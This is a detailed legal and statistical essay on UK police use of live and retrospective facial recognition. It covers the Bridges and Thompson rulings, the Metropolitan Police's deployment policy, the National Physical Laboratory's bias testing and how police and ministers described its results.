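Two cases about stop and search show how much discretion courts will let the police have. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, a police officer in an authorised area could search someone on a hunch, and in 2010 the European Court of Human Rights held that this left too much room for arbitrary decisions. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a different power to search for weapons. To use it, the police had to have evidence of a threat, limit the search to a defined area and period, and explain themselves to the person they stopped.

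The test is separate from proportionality, since a clear rule may still go too far. But judges demand more precise rules for more intrusive measures. In Bridges, the Court of Appeal treated live facial recognition as more intrusive than keeping photographs but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints or DNA. The technology processes sensitive data automatically, and most of the people it scans are of no interest to the police.

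South Wales Police failed this test on who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. One policy let officers list "other persons where intelligence is required", which could have meant almost anyone, and none of the force's documents contained criteria for choosing a location. The appeal judges left the force to write better rules and did not require the limits that Bridges's barrister had proposed, such as listing only serious criminals or using the cameras only where the police had reason to expect someone on the list.

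This test depends little on how accurate the software is. The High Court in Bridges said that the rules need not specify the "sensitivity settings", and neither of the appeal judges' two concerns was about those settings. A police force could therefore pass by publishing clear rules for a system it had never tested.

### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner, walked past the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist for breaching bail and was suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson himself. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. They stopped after checking his brother's police record. Thompson also showed them a picture of his passport on his phone. Big Brother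 Watch, the civil liberties group that supported his case, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, filed a claim in May 2024 challenging the policy that had applied at the time of the stop. The Metropolitan Police (the Met) asked for a pause to review it, accepted that parts were not clearly expressed, and published a new policy on 11 September. The claimants challenged the new policy instead. In December they agreed to withdraw the original claims, and the Met agreed to pay Thompson an undisclosed sum, which settled his claim for damages. The case continued without any dispute about how the police had treated him.

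Under the new policy, the Met may use live facial recognition only in three "use cases":

| Use case | Where the cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | Small areas with high or fast-rising crime, areas where missing people are likely to be, and access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: people suspected of the main offences in that area or of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. For missing people: everyone the Met is looking for as missing |
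| Protective security | Critical infrastructure, or public events facing a threat, and the area around them | Mainly people suspected of serious crime or of offences that threaten public safety, people with terrorism convictions, and people wanted by the courts |
| Specific intelligence | Places where intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to be | People suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and victims of serious crime |

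To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons with sides of 200 metres. It scores each one on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened, and takes the scores of neighbouring hexagons into account. The policy defines a hotspot as an area in the top quarter of its local command area. An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply in writing and include an equality assessment and a data protection impact assessment. The policy sets out in more detail how the authorising officer should decide whether the deployment is proportionate.

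### Why the claim failed

The claimants accepted that the police could use facial recognition in principle. They argued that the new policy still allowed officers to choose virtually any crowded part of London and hope that someone on the list would walk past. On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim.

Much of the argument was about "operational experience", which the police may use alongside crime data to identify a hotspot. The claimants thought this was too subjective. The judges read the phrase to mean the knowledge of the organisation as a whole, applied to a specific question about crime rates, and considered that very different from one officer's hunch.

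The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, who had also represented Bridges, pointed out that a man who lived and committed crimes in south-west London could be on a watchlist in the north-east. The judges replied that the policy often does link the people on the list to the place, because it refers to the main types of offence in each hotspot. It requires no such link for people suspected of serious crime or wanted by the courts, but the judges, who described the policy as "a long way from Bridges", thought the rest of it, especially the proportionality check, protected the public from arbitrary decisions.

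In written submissions, the Equality and Human Rights Commission asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive the technology was now that the police used it on such a scale. It also warned that the cameras could discourage people from protesting. The judges saw no evidence that the technology had changed significantly since Bridges. The Commission's statistician had analysed 130 deployments, which scanned about 1.7 million people in total. An average deployment scanned about 13,000 people against a list of 15,537 names and found roughly nine people on the list. These figures would help someone argue that the benefits did not justify the intrusion, but the claimants had not argued this.

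### The evidence the judges refused

The claimants' expert, Martin Utley, is a professor of operational research at University College London. He estimated that 47% of London could count as a crime hotspot, or 85% if access routes were included. Lindsey Chiswick, who is responsible for facial recognition at the Met, objected that he had included private buildings, back gardens and the Thames. The Met calculated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts of them where it could physically deploy the cameras covered 7.6%. Utley then counted only roads and paths, and arrived at 62%.

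Some of this disagreement may come from the wording of the policy. An area can qualify because its crime rate is in the top quarter or because the rate is rising faster than in three-quarters of other areas. If the two groups did not overlap, half of London would qualify, which is close to Utley's 47%. The scores Chiswick described appear to measure the amount of crime and not the trend, so the Met may be using less discretion than the policy allows.

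Holgate and Farbey did not pursue the disagreement. They refused to admit Utley's reports because judges in judicial review accept expert evidence only if they reasonably need it to decide a point of public law. In their view, the size of the area was not inherently connected to whether the rules were clear. They also noted that Utley had considered only one of the policy's conditions, and that his instructions had not covered the number of people on the streets, although the claimants complained about crowded places. Farbey compared the exchange between Utley and Chiswick to ping pong, and the court then also refused Chiswick's final statement in reply.

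The judges had good reason to say that Utley had left out the policy's other conditions, but their point about the size of the area seems too strong. South Wales Police lost because their rules did not limit where the cameras could go, and a limit that rules out almost no streets is not very different from no limit.

Carlo had watched the police use the technology since 2017 and had seen them stop Thompson. The judges held that most of her first statement was opinion, which she could not give because she was not an independent expert. They excluded two later statements entirely. One contained a first-hand account of an officer trying to stop a passer-by for covering his face. The judges considered this irrelevant because the claim was about the wording of the policy, not what officers did in practice.

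A claimant who wants judges to examine a test will have to make the test's flaw part of the legal claim from the start. An expert could then explain why the test cannot support the police's conclusion, and the judges in the Law Society case accepted that kind of help in principle. Utley's figures were of little use to the claimants because their legal argument did not depend on how much of London was covered.

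### An evaluation that nobody challenged

Unlike South Wales Police in 2017, the Met had an independent evaluation of its software (Mansfield's 2023 study). Neither side took the judges through the text. The judges relied on Chiswick's description, that the study had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by sex or race, and noted that the claimants did not dispute its method or results. In *Just saying*, Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues ask why nobody disputed them. They point out that a difference can be unfair without being statistically significant, and that the software did show racial bias when set to a lower threshold.

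The claimants also made no claim under the equality duty, under which Bridges had established that the police must look for bias. Squires suggested that the cameras might end up disproportionately in areas with many ethnic minority residents, but the judges called the point "no more than faintly asserted". The claimants never developed these concerns into a separate legal challenge, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary. The judges accepted, however, that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the "in accordance with the law" test. Someone with good evidence of unequal error rates could try that argument as well as the equality duty.

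The judges asked for a note on the system's errors when used on the street. From January to 10 September 2024, the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces. It recorded none among the 453 alerts in the rest of that year, and 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. In July 2024 it had raised the threshold for an alert from 0.6 to 0.64, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

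The judges made a technical mistake of their own about the watchlists. They said that if a list could locate some people, adding others with no connection to the area would cause no more intrusion on innocent passers-by. The cameras scan everyone anyway, but a longer list produces more false alerts. In Mansfield's figures, which the judges had quoted earlier in the judgment, false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. If two-thirds of the names had no connection to the area, removing them would prevent about two-thirds of the false alerts at the same threshold.

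The mistake may not have changed the result, because the judges were deciding whether the rules were clear. But it bears on how well judges can assess an evaluation, because they had the relevant figures and did not see what followed from them. An expert could have explained it in a paragraph, but probably no one did because accuracy was not in dispute and neither side had much reason to.

### What the ruling left undecided

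The police described the result more broadly than the judges had. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes them as saying that their use of the technology was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards". The judges, Holgate and Farbey, had stressed that they were not concerned with the merits of facial recognition, and had ruled only on whether the policy was clear enough. They did not decide whether any particular deployment was proportionate or whether officers followed the policy.

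William Page, a legal scholar at Birmingham, criticised the claimants' narrow approach in a post for Inforrm, a media law blog. The judges never considered whether the Met needed to use the technology as it did, and Page thought the weak argument about discrimination was a missed opportunity. He also regretted that the case left open the use of permanent cameras and the reuse of watchlists.

There were reasons to keep the claim narrow. Bridges had won on the same ground, but his proportionality argument had failed because the Court of Appeal considered the effect on someone who was merely scanned negligible. An equality claim would also have been harder to win against the Met than against South Wales Police, because the Met could produce Mansfield's study. But such a claim would have required the judges to decide whether that study was good enough, which no British court has yet had to do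 for a facial recognition test.

Holgate and Farbey declined to consider permanent cameras because it would involve speculation, although the Met had already installed some in Croydon. Two months later, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. More than 470,000 people had passed the Croydon cameras during a six-month pilot, which led to 173 arrests. In *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, Foot (2026) quotes Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, who wanted the Met to pause until Parliament had passed a dedicated law.

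Thompson said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. Unless a higher court overturns the ruling, the Met can continue to rely on it.

### Do written rules protect the public or the police?

Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a post on the blog of the chambers whose barristers represented the Met, gives a favourable account. On this account, the claimants in Thompson lost because Bridges had shown the Met what troubled the Court of Appeal and led it to write a policy that dealt with those problems.

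There is some evidence for this. Big Brother Watch says the new policy removed broad categories from the watchlists, including victims and associates of other people on the list. Victims of serious crime can still be listed, but only if the police have specific intelligence about where they are likely to be. Chiswick named several busy places that did not qualify as crime hotspots, including Tower Bridge and Tate Modern. But the improvement came four years after the Bridges appeal. Big Brother Watch credits its lawsuit, but the Met had decided on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, to review the policy. The lawsuit may have influenced the new policy's content, but it did not start the review.

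The less favourable view is that a detailed policy now protects the system from scrutiny. The Met's records show watchlists of exactly the same size, each with more than 10,000 names, at different locations. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the police might have used the same list twice. But they drew no conclusion, because the claimants had not challenged how the police applied the policy. A force with a good policy could therefore win a case like this even if its officers ignored that policy.

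Claimants can also use the policy against the Met, though. English courts generally expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. A claimant could argue that a reused list did not match the main offences in the second hotspot, or that an officer had approved a deployment with an equality assessment that did not cover error rates. Before 2024, claimants had fewer clear rules to hold the police to. The ruling in Thompson does not prevent such a claim, and the judges practically described one when they explained what the claimants had failed to plead.

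Proving it would be difficult because the Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours. Oswald and colleagues point out that nobody can then independently check how the police compiled the list or whom the cameras missed. As in South Wales, a rule that protects people's privacy also removes evidence about how the system performs. A court could check whether the police had followed the policy only if they kept some anonymous record, such as the number of people listed for each reason.

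### How American courts review technical evidence

Federal judges in the United States are more used to examining an agency's technical work. Under the "arbitrary and capricious" standard, they generally consider only the record the agency had when it made its decision, so the agency cannot defend that decision with a study commissioned for the lawsuit. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and explain how they support its choice. The road safety regulator had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, and it lost partly because it had not considered requiring airbags alone.

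*Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) dealt directly with the quality of tests. The Environmental Protection Agency had limited the dust that new cement plants could emit, relying on measurements at existing plants. It disclosed the details of these tests only after it had set the limits, and it did not respond to detailed criticism of how it ran them. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the matter back so that the agency could answer. The judges had to find only that the criticism was serious and that the agency had ignored it, not that the critics were right.

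British judges could review a police evaluation in the same way, by asking whether the force had published its test, whether anyone had identified an important flaw and whether the force had a sensible reply. This would be more demanding than accepting an official's summary, as the judges did in Thompson, but would not require them to choose a sample size or an acceptable error rate. It would work only if the force disclosed enough for outsiders to find the flaws.

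American judges also defer to agencies on difficult science. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its own field at the frontiers of science.

The American standard is weaker than the one in Bridges when an agency lacks evidence. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the communications regulator's decision to relax its limits on media ownership, although the regulator had poor data on how this would affect ownership by women and minorities. The regulator had asked the public for better data without success, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not generally require agencies to conduct their own studies. The British equality duty would have required the regulator to take reasonable steps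 to fill the gap itself.

The Act also covers only federal agencies. A claimant could not use it against a city police department such as Detroit's, and most American policing is local.

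## What the police tested after Bridges

South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition after it lost in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. It announced a return to regular use on 5 April 2023, the day the National Physical Laboratory's study of its software came out. In between, the government and the College of Policing revised the rules for every force in England and Wales. The court had found that the force never checked its software for bias, and a serious test followed, which suggests that the ruling worked. But the police also had other reasons to test, and the study showed less than they claimed.

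### The pause and the Cardiff trials

The force had run 69 trials between 2017 and 2020, according to Computer Weekly, but researchers at Cardiff University could not quantify any effect on crime. The force did not see the ruling as a reason to stop, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Welsh police's face tech use ruled unlawful* (2020) quotes it calling the court case a "welcome and important step".

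South Wales Police first brought the cameras back for more trials. Jacques (2022), in *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology*, reported that these would take place in Cardiff city centre on 19 March 2022, 19 months after the ruling. The trials were meant to ensure that there was "no risk of breaching equality requirements through bias or discrimination".

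The force was therefore scanning the public again before it had the evidence, although the Court of Appeal had said that the equality duty applies to trials too. The force had a better excuse than in 2017, because the laboratory needed footage of real crowds, in which people walk behind one another and wear sunglasses. But the laboratory later compared the footage with its own lists of faces, so the police could have recorded the crowd without also searching it for wanted people.

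On 4 April 2022, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords that South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police had found no evidence of bias in their algorithms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Live Facial Recognition* (2022). The laboratory began collecting data three months later. South Wales Police had lost Bridges after giving the judges much the same answer.

The Met, which had not been a party to the case, also used facial recognition without waiting for test results. It scanned 144,366 people in six deployments between February and July 2022 and made eight arrests, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition*.

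### New instructions for every force

The government began by revising its 2013 code on surveillance cameras. Under the Home Office's *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), police forces and councils should satisfy themselves that a system "does not produce unacceptable bias", which is close to the judgment's wording. Chief officers should take account of any harm the algorithm might do to protected groups. A force that departs from the code must give clear reasons.

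The new code took effect on 12 January 2022. The Home Office said in its announcement, *Update to surveillance camera code* (2021), that the code placed no additional burden on users. Its *Explanatory memorandum to the Surveillance Code of Practice* (2022) adds that the code does not change how the police can use cameras. Legally, this is fair, because the equality duty already applied to every force. But the code gave chief constables little guidance on what sort of test to commission. Tony Porter, a former surveillance camera watchdog, called it "bare bones", according to BBC News' *New police CCTV use rules criticised as bare bones*.

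The College of Policing went further with national guidance, on which it had consulted the public in May and June 2021. Its *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* (2022) announced the guidance on 22 March 2022, three days after the planned trial in Cardiff. The section on testing, *Key performance metrics* (2022), allows forces to start from the large public tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, but makes them responsible for understanding how those results relate to their own software. It adds that measuring the software they use, on realistic data, "will usually be informative".

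That is only advice, so a force could decide that NIST's figures were enough. After Bridges, though, it would be taking a risk if NIST had tested a different version.

The College's 0.1% limit on false positives is also lenient. It equals Mansfield's average for older versions of the NEC software, and it applies to the crowd as a whole, so a force can meet it even if one group suffers most of the errors. Under the laboratory's scaling rule, the length of the watchlist and the size of the crowd affect the number of false alerts equally, but the College wrote that the length of the watchlist matters less.

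### How the laboratory ran the test

In August 2021 the Home Office gave the Met money to test facial recognition, and the laboratory won the contract at the end of the year. The Met supplied the server, the software licence and a large set of custody photographs. NEC wrote a program to run thousands of searches automatically. The police paid for the study and helped with it, but the laboratory followed international standards for biometric testing, and outside specialists, including some at the University of Kent, reviewed the work. The police had not given the judges in Bridges a comparable study.

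The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, most of them through agencies for film extras. The rest were police cadets, some as young as 12. In July and August 2022 the volunteers mingled with the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Queen Street, Cardiff, where Bridges had come across the cameras in 2017. Each volunteer wore a badge with a barcode, which staff scanned after every walk past the cameras. Together they made about 4,000 passes.

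None of the volunteers was on the police's own watchlist. The laboratory saved the video and ran it through the software that autumn. It added the volunteers' photographs to the list to measure how often the software recognised them. It counted false positives using a list of about 178,000 "filler" images, which were custody photographs of other people, so any match between a volunteer and a filler image had to be wrong. The laboratory ignored matches involving passers-by because nobody could tell which were correct.

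The laboratory knew how many times people from each group had walked past, so it could calculate a rate for each group. Edgell did not have those counts to go with his 290 alerts.

The filler list was about 20 times as long as any the police had used, to produce enough false positives to study. It contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, so that no group would have more lookalikes just because more of its faces were on the list.

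The first results in Cardiff were poor. The cameras failed when temperatures reached 33°C, and the replacement equipment captured smaller faces at worse angles. The laboratory therefore relaxed the settings that determine which faces the software tries to match, and did the same for the London footage. At a threshold of 0.60, the recognition rate rose from 85% to 89% and the false positive rate from 0.25% to 0.30%. The study's headline figures come from the relaxed settings.

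### False alerts per 100,000 passers-by

Percentages this small are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into a number of people. At 0.60 with the relaxed settings, the false positive rate against 178,000 images was 0.30%. A list of 10,000 images is 17.8 times shorter, so the expected number of false alerts among 100,000 people who are not on it is:

(0.0030 ÷ 17.8) × 100,000 ≈ 17

The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

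| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts per 100,000, list of 10,000 | False alerts per 100,000, list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Under 4 | Under 1 |
| 0.62 | 82% | Under 4 | Under 1 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 14 | 1.4 |
| 0.60, relaxed settings | 89% | 17 | 1.7 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 65 | 6.5 |

The software made no false matches in 4,000 attempts at 0.64, but the entry there is above zero because the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 4,000 by the usual statistical standard. Scaled down to a list of 10,000, that is about 4 in 100,000.

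The Met was using watchlists of nearly 10,000 images and South Wales Police watchlists of about 1,000, so at the same threshold a passer-by in Cardiff was about a tenth as likely to trigger a false alert. Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 would nearly eliminate false alerts, but the police would miss 21 of every 100 listed people who walked past instead of 6.

All these figures are below the College's ceiling of 100 false alerts per 100,000. A force could therefore run the software at 0.56 and stay well within the limit, even though the laboratory found the clearest racial difference at that setting.

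### Who the software wrongly matched

At 0.56 the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers to someone on the filler list. Of these, 22 were Black, eight were Asian and three were white. Black volunteers made 29% of the passes and white volunteers 45%, so in proportion to their passes, Black volunteers were about 11 times as likely as white volunteers to be wrongly matched. The difference was statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce one so large. At 0.58 the software wrongly matched 15 people, 11 of them Black and none white.

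The legal scholar Marion Oswald told MPs about the result for the 0.56 setting, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. She argued that officers cannot judge an alert properly unless they understand the system's settings and the risk of error that comes with them.

The laboratory also estimated what would happen with realistic watchlists. It took the volunteers' still photographs, counted the wrong matches with each group on the filler list, and scaled each count to the number of people from that group on a typical police list. If s is the average number of wrong matches with a group, n the number of filler images of that group and m the number on the police list, the estimate is the sum of s × (m ÷ n) over all the groups. The laboratory assumed that a watchlist would resemble the people each force arrests. Its results, per 100,000 searches,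 were:

| Person searched for | Met list of 10,000, threshold 0.60 | Met list of 10,000, threshold 0.56 | South Wales list of 1,000, threshold 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Asian men | 22 | 98 | 1.5 |
| Black women | 21 | 109 | 0.8 |
| Black men | 23 | 93 | 1.2 |
| White women | 0 | 4 | 0.7 |
| White men | 0 | 17 | 3.1 |

With the Met's watchlist and a threshold of 0.56, the software would wrongly match Black women about 27 times as often as white women. With the South Wales list at the same threshold, white men would have the highest rate of false matches, presumably because most people on that list would be white men. These estimates depend on very few people (17 volunteers at 0.56 and four at 0.60), so the exact figures are unreliable. But they support the point that fairness depends on who is on the watchlist as well as on the software.

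### The seven false matches at 0.60

The police relied on the result at a threshold of 0.60, where the software, using the relaxed settings, wrongly matched seven volunteers. Mansfield reported that the imbalance between groups was not statistically significant and concluded that the system was equitable at 0.60 or above.

Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, objected in the Guardian in August 2025 that seven cases were far too few to support the Met's public claims. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes him as calling them "a weak statistical basis to make universal claims". Mansfield's breakdown strengthens the objection, because four of the seven were Asian, three were Black and none was white.

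Chance could have produced this. Asian and Black volunteers made 55% of the passes. If the software were equally likely to make a mistake about anyone, the probability that all seven would be Asian or Black is:

0.55⁷ ≈ 0.015

That is 1.5%, below the laboratory's usual 5% cut-off for significance, so this simple calculation suggests a significant result, contrary to the laboratory's conclusion. Two-thirds of the filler images showed Asian or Black people, and using that share would give about 6%, but the people at risk of a false match were the volunteers. Mansfield names the statistical test used for recognition rates but not the one used for false matches, so the disagreement is hard to resolve.

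The calculation is rough because it does not account for some volunteers walking past more often than others. It also singles out white people for comparison after the result is known, which makes any pattern look more surprising. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, a group that made only 26% of the passes. The probability of all seven being in that age group by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. If many of the Asian and Black volunteers were in their twenties, age could explain part of what looks like a racial difference.

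Even if the difference is real, seven cases are too few to show how large it is. By the usual statistical standard, they are compatible with Asian and Black people being only about 1.2 times as likely as white people to be wrongly matched, or many times as likely. The fair conclusion would have been that the study could not rule out a substantial difference at 0.60. Researchers who later tested other software for Essex Police were less reassuring about a similar result. Four of their six false matches were Black people, who made up a quarter of the sample. The researchers called this "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. By the same kind of calculation, the probability of at least four arising by chance was about 4%.

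Part of the problem is that one of the laboratory's fairness criteria treats a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant. A small test rarely finds significant differences, so a force could improve its chances of passing by testing less. The laboratory tried to guard against this with its very large filler list. It also chose not to apply the stricter cut-offs that statisticians often use when making many comparisons, which made it more likely to report a difference.

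The Met responded to the criticism that the technology was "reliable and effective" and that only one in more than 33,000 matches had been wrong in 2024. The figure is actually one false alert per roughly 33,000 faces scanned, or about 3 per 100,000. It suggests that mistakes are rare, but it doesn't show who suffers from them, which was Fussey's point.

The Met could have made a better argument, that any difference between groups was too small to matter in practice. Another of the laboratory's criteria allows such a difference, and the argument is reasonable at 0.64, the threshold the Met was using by then. No volunteer set off a false alert at that setting. Fussey complained that the laboratory had not assessed false matches there. The laboratory had run the software at 0.64, but with no errors to compare, it could not say whether the groups would differ in a larger test. At the Met's rate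 of false alerts, the 4.6 million faces scanned in England and Wales in 2024 would have produced about 140. Even if most of those people were Black, few would have been stopped as a result, though the argument gets weaker as the police scan more people.

### What the police and ministers claimed

South Wales Police went well beyond the laboratory's conclusion. In its statement of 5 April 2023, carried in Carmarthenshire News Online's *Commitment to facial recognition technology reaffirmed*, the force said there was "no risk" of the technology breaching equality requirements through bias, which no test of this size could establish. It also said that its use of the technology did not discriminate by gender, age or race. The Home Office's *Equalities impact assessment* (2025) similarly reported no statistically significant difference in performance by gender, age or ethnicity at the settings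 the police use.

This is wrong about age, because at a threshold of 0.60 the software recognised 84% of volunteers under 21 and 93% of those over 42, and both figures differed significantly from the rest. Mansfield thought this was partly because most of the youngest volunteers were cadets who came on the most crowded day, when taller people hid shorter ones from the cameras. But taller people would also hide shorter ones on a real high street.

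The software recognised Black women 83% of the time, against 90% for everyone else. The laboratory calculated a 5.1% probability of a difference this large arising by chance, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A missed match does not harm a suspect who is avoiding the police, but it matters when the police are looking for a missing woman.

The claims about still photographs also need qualifying. The software found the right person every time, and the police announced in Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) that retrospective searches showed no demographic variation. But the volunteers' photographs were at most a day or two old, and staff usually retook any that came out badly. An image from a doorbell camera would be a harder test. The finding also covers only whether the software ranked the right person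 first. When the laboratory looked at wrong matches that scored 0.56 or more, 11 of the 17 people involved were Black.

Big Brother Watch drew the opposite lesson from the study. Its legal officer, Madeleine Stone, argued that the police should not use a technology at all if it is biased at some settings, according to ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras*. Her argument seems too strong if the police reliably use a safe setting, but Chief Inspector Scott Lloyd of South Wales Police told a group of Welsh politicians in June 2023 that the force might change the settings if there was an intelligence case for it. Open Rights Group's *South Wales Police state their case for using facial recognition* gives the example of accepting lower accuracy to find a particular target. Mansfield had recommended a setting of 0.60 or above "where operationally possible", and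 a force that goes lower can no longer rely on the study's main finding.

### Would the police have tested anyway?

The police gave the ruling some of the credit. Mark Travis, an assistant chief constable in South Wales, told Jacques in 2022 that the legal challenge had enabled the force to ensure its use of the technology was "responsible, proportionate and fair". In April 2023 the force said the judgment had highlighted areas the force needed to resolve, including the equality duty, and that the study completed this work. The UK government's *Government Response to the Justice and Home Affairs Committee’s letter* presents the laboratory's test as an answer to the court's finding on bias.

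These statements are not entirely reliable, because a force that has lost in court has an interest in presenting whatever it does next as compliance. The force's actions are better evidence. South Wales Police stopped using live facial recognition on the streets for 19 months, resumed only for trials, and waited for the study before returning to normal use. This would be hard to explain if the ruling had made no difference. The study also concentrated on race, sex and age, and the court had criticised the force for not checking for bias by race and sex.

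There are signs that some testing would have happened without Bridges. In February 2020, six months before the appeal ruling, the laboratory and the Met published an evaluation of the Met's trials. NIST had tested NEC's algorithms too. On the day of the judgment, Jeremy Vaughan, the national police lead on facial recognition, said that work on policies was "already underway", according to Government Transformation's *Judge strikes down use of facial recognition technology by police*. The Met, which had not lost any case, obtained the money for the 2023 study. Neither the police's published explanation of why they tested nor Mansfield's list of objectives mentions the judgment.

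The Met's role is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equality duty also applied to the Met and its lawyers could read the judgment. Lindsey Chiswick of the Met told Computer Weekly that the 2023 study gave the police their first independent scientific evidence on accuracy and demographic differences. By then the Met had been using the technology on and off for almost seven years. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023) criticised this delay and noted that the Met's ten trials between 2016 and 2019 had used a threshold of 0.55. That is below the level at which the laboratory later found more false matches for Black people, although the Met was running older software during the trials.

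The police would probably have kept measuring accuracy even without the ruling, because they wanted to expand the technology and needed to defend it. The ruling made it much riskier not to compare error rates between groups, and it gave South Wales Police a reason to wait for the results. It may also have influenced forces not involved in the case. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) attributes the force's decision to test its own software partly to the College's guidance and partly to case law.

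The study helped the technology spread. The ten camera vans that the government introduced in August 2025 use the same algorithm, and the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* cites the 2023 results in their support. Computer Weekly reported that Essex Police even cited the finding about the 0.60 threshold for another company's software, although thresholds do not carry over between products.

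In March 2025 South Wales ordered another fairness test of live facial recognition from the laboratory, to run from June to September. The Police and Crime Commissioner for South Wales' *Equitability Testing for LFR* (2025) puts the price at £140,400, including tax. This figure could help claimants. The equality duty requires only reasonable steps, but a large force that had never tested its cameras would find it hard to argue that it could not reasonably spend this much.

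## When tests find bias and use continues

Paying for a test does not oblige the police to act on the result. In September 2024 Britain's police chiefs learned that the face-matching software for searching the Police National Database was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the match threshold to reduce the bias. A month later they reversed the decision because forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads.

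Wilding and Boffey revealed this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* in December 2025, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. At the current rate of about 25,000 searches a month, 3,500 would produce a possible match instead of 14,000. According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but there were complaints that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful.

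There had been earlier warnings. Police have been able to search the database by face since 2013 or 2014, and ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. After an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests found that the software returned seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

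### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, on photographs of 401 of the volunteers from its 2022 work on live recognition. It searched for these people among nearly 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and ethnicity as before. When the right person's photograph was in the collection, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches with the right photograph removed, so any match above the threshold had to be wrong.

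At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The differences were larger still when the laboratory also separated men from women:

| Threshold | Right person found | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
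| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

The last six columns show how often a search for someone in that group produced a wrong match.

Newspapers reported that the software made false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio was measured at a threshold of 0.80 and is very imprecise, because the figure for white people probably rests on a single wrong match. Still, the gap is far too large to be chance. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 looks like an improvement if fairness is judged by the ratio alone, which drops below five, but nearly three-quarters of searches for Black women then produce a wrong match.

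The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use. But according to the government's *Summary* of the test, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower. The police were therefore almost certainly using a setting at which the differences between groups were statistically significant. The differences were not significant at 0.85.

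The laboratory's collection had a different mix of faces from the real database, though, with about 30,000 images from each of six groups. If the 19 million real custody images resemble the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 1% show Black women and 69% show white men. A search for a Black woman would then cover about six times as many images of Black women as in the test, while a search for a white man would cover more than 400 times as many images of white men. Because most wrong matches are with someone of the same sex and ethnicity, real searches at the same threshold would produce more wrong matches for every group, and the gap between groups could be much smaller than in the test, or reversed. To find out, the laboratory would have to repeat the test on a collection with the same mix of faces as the real database.

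### Did the police break the equality duty?

The decision to lower the threshold again is hard to challenge under the equality duty. In Bridges, South Wales Police lost because they had never looked for bias. In 2024 the police chiefs knew about the bias, tried a remedy and recorded how it affected bias by race, age and sex as well as their own work. A public body that has done this rigorously may decide how much weight to give equality.

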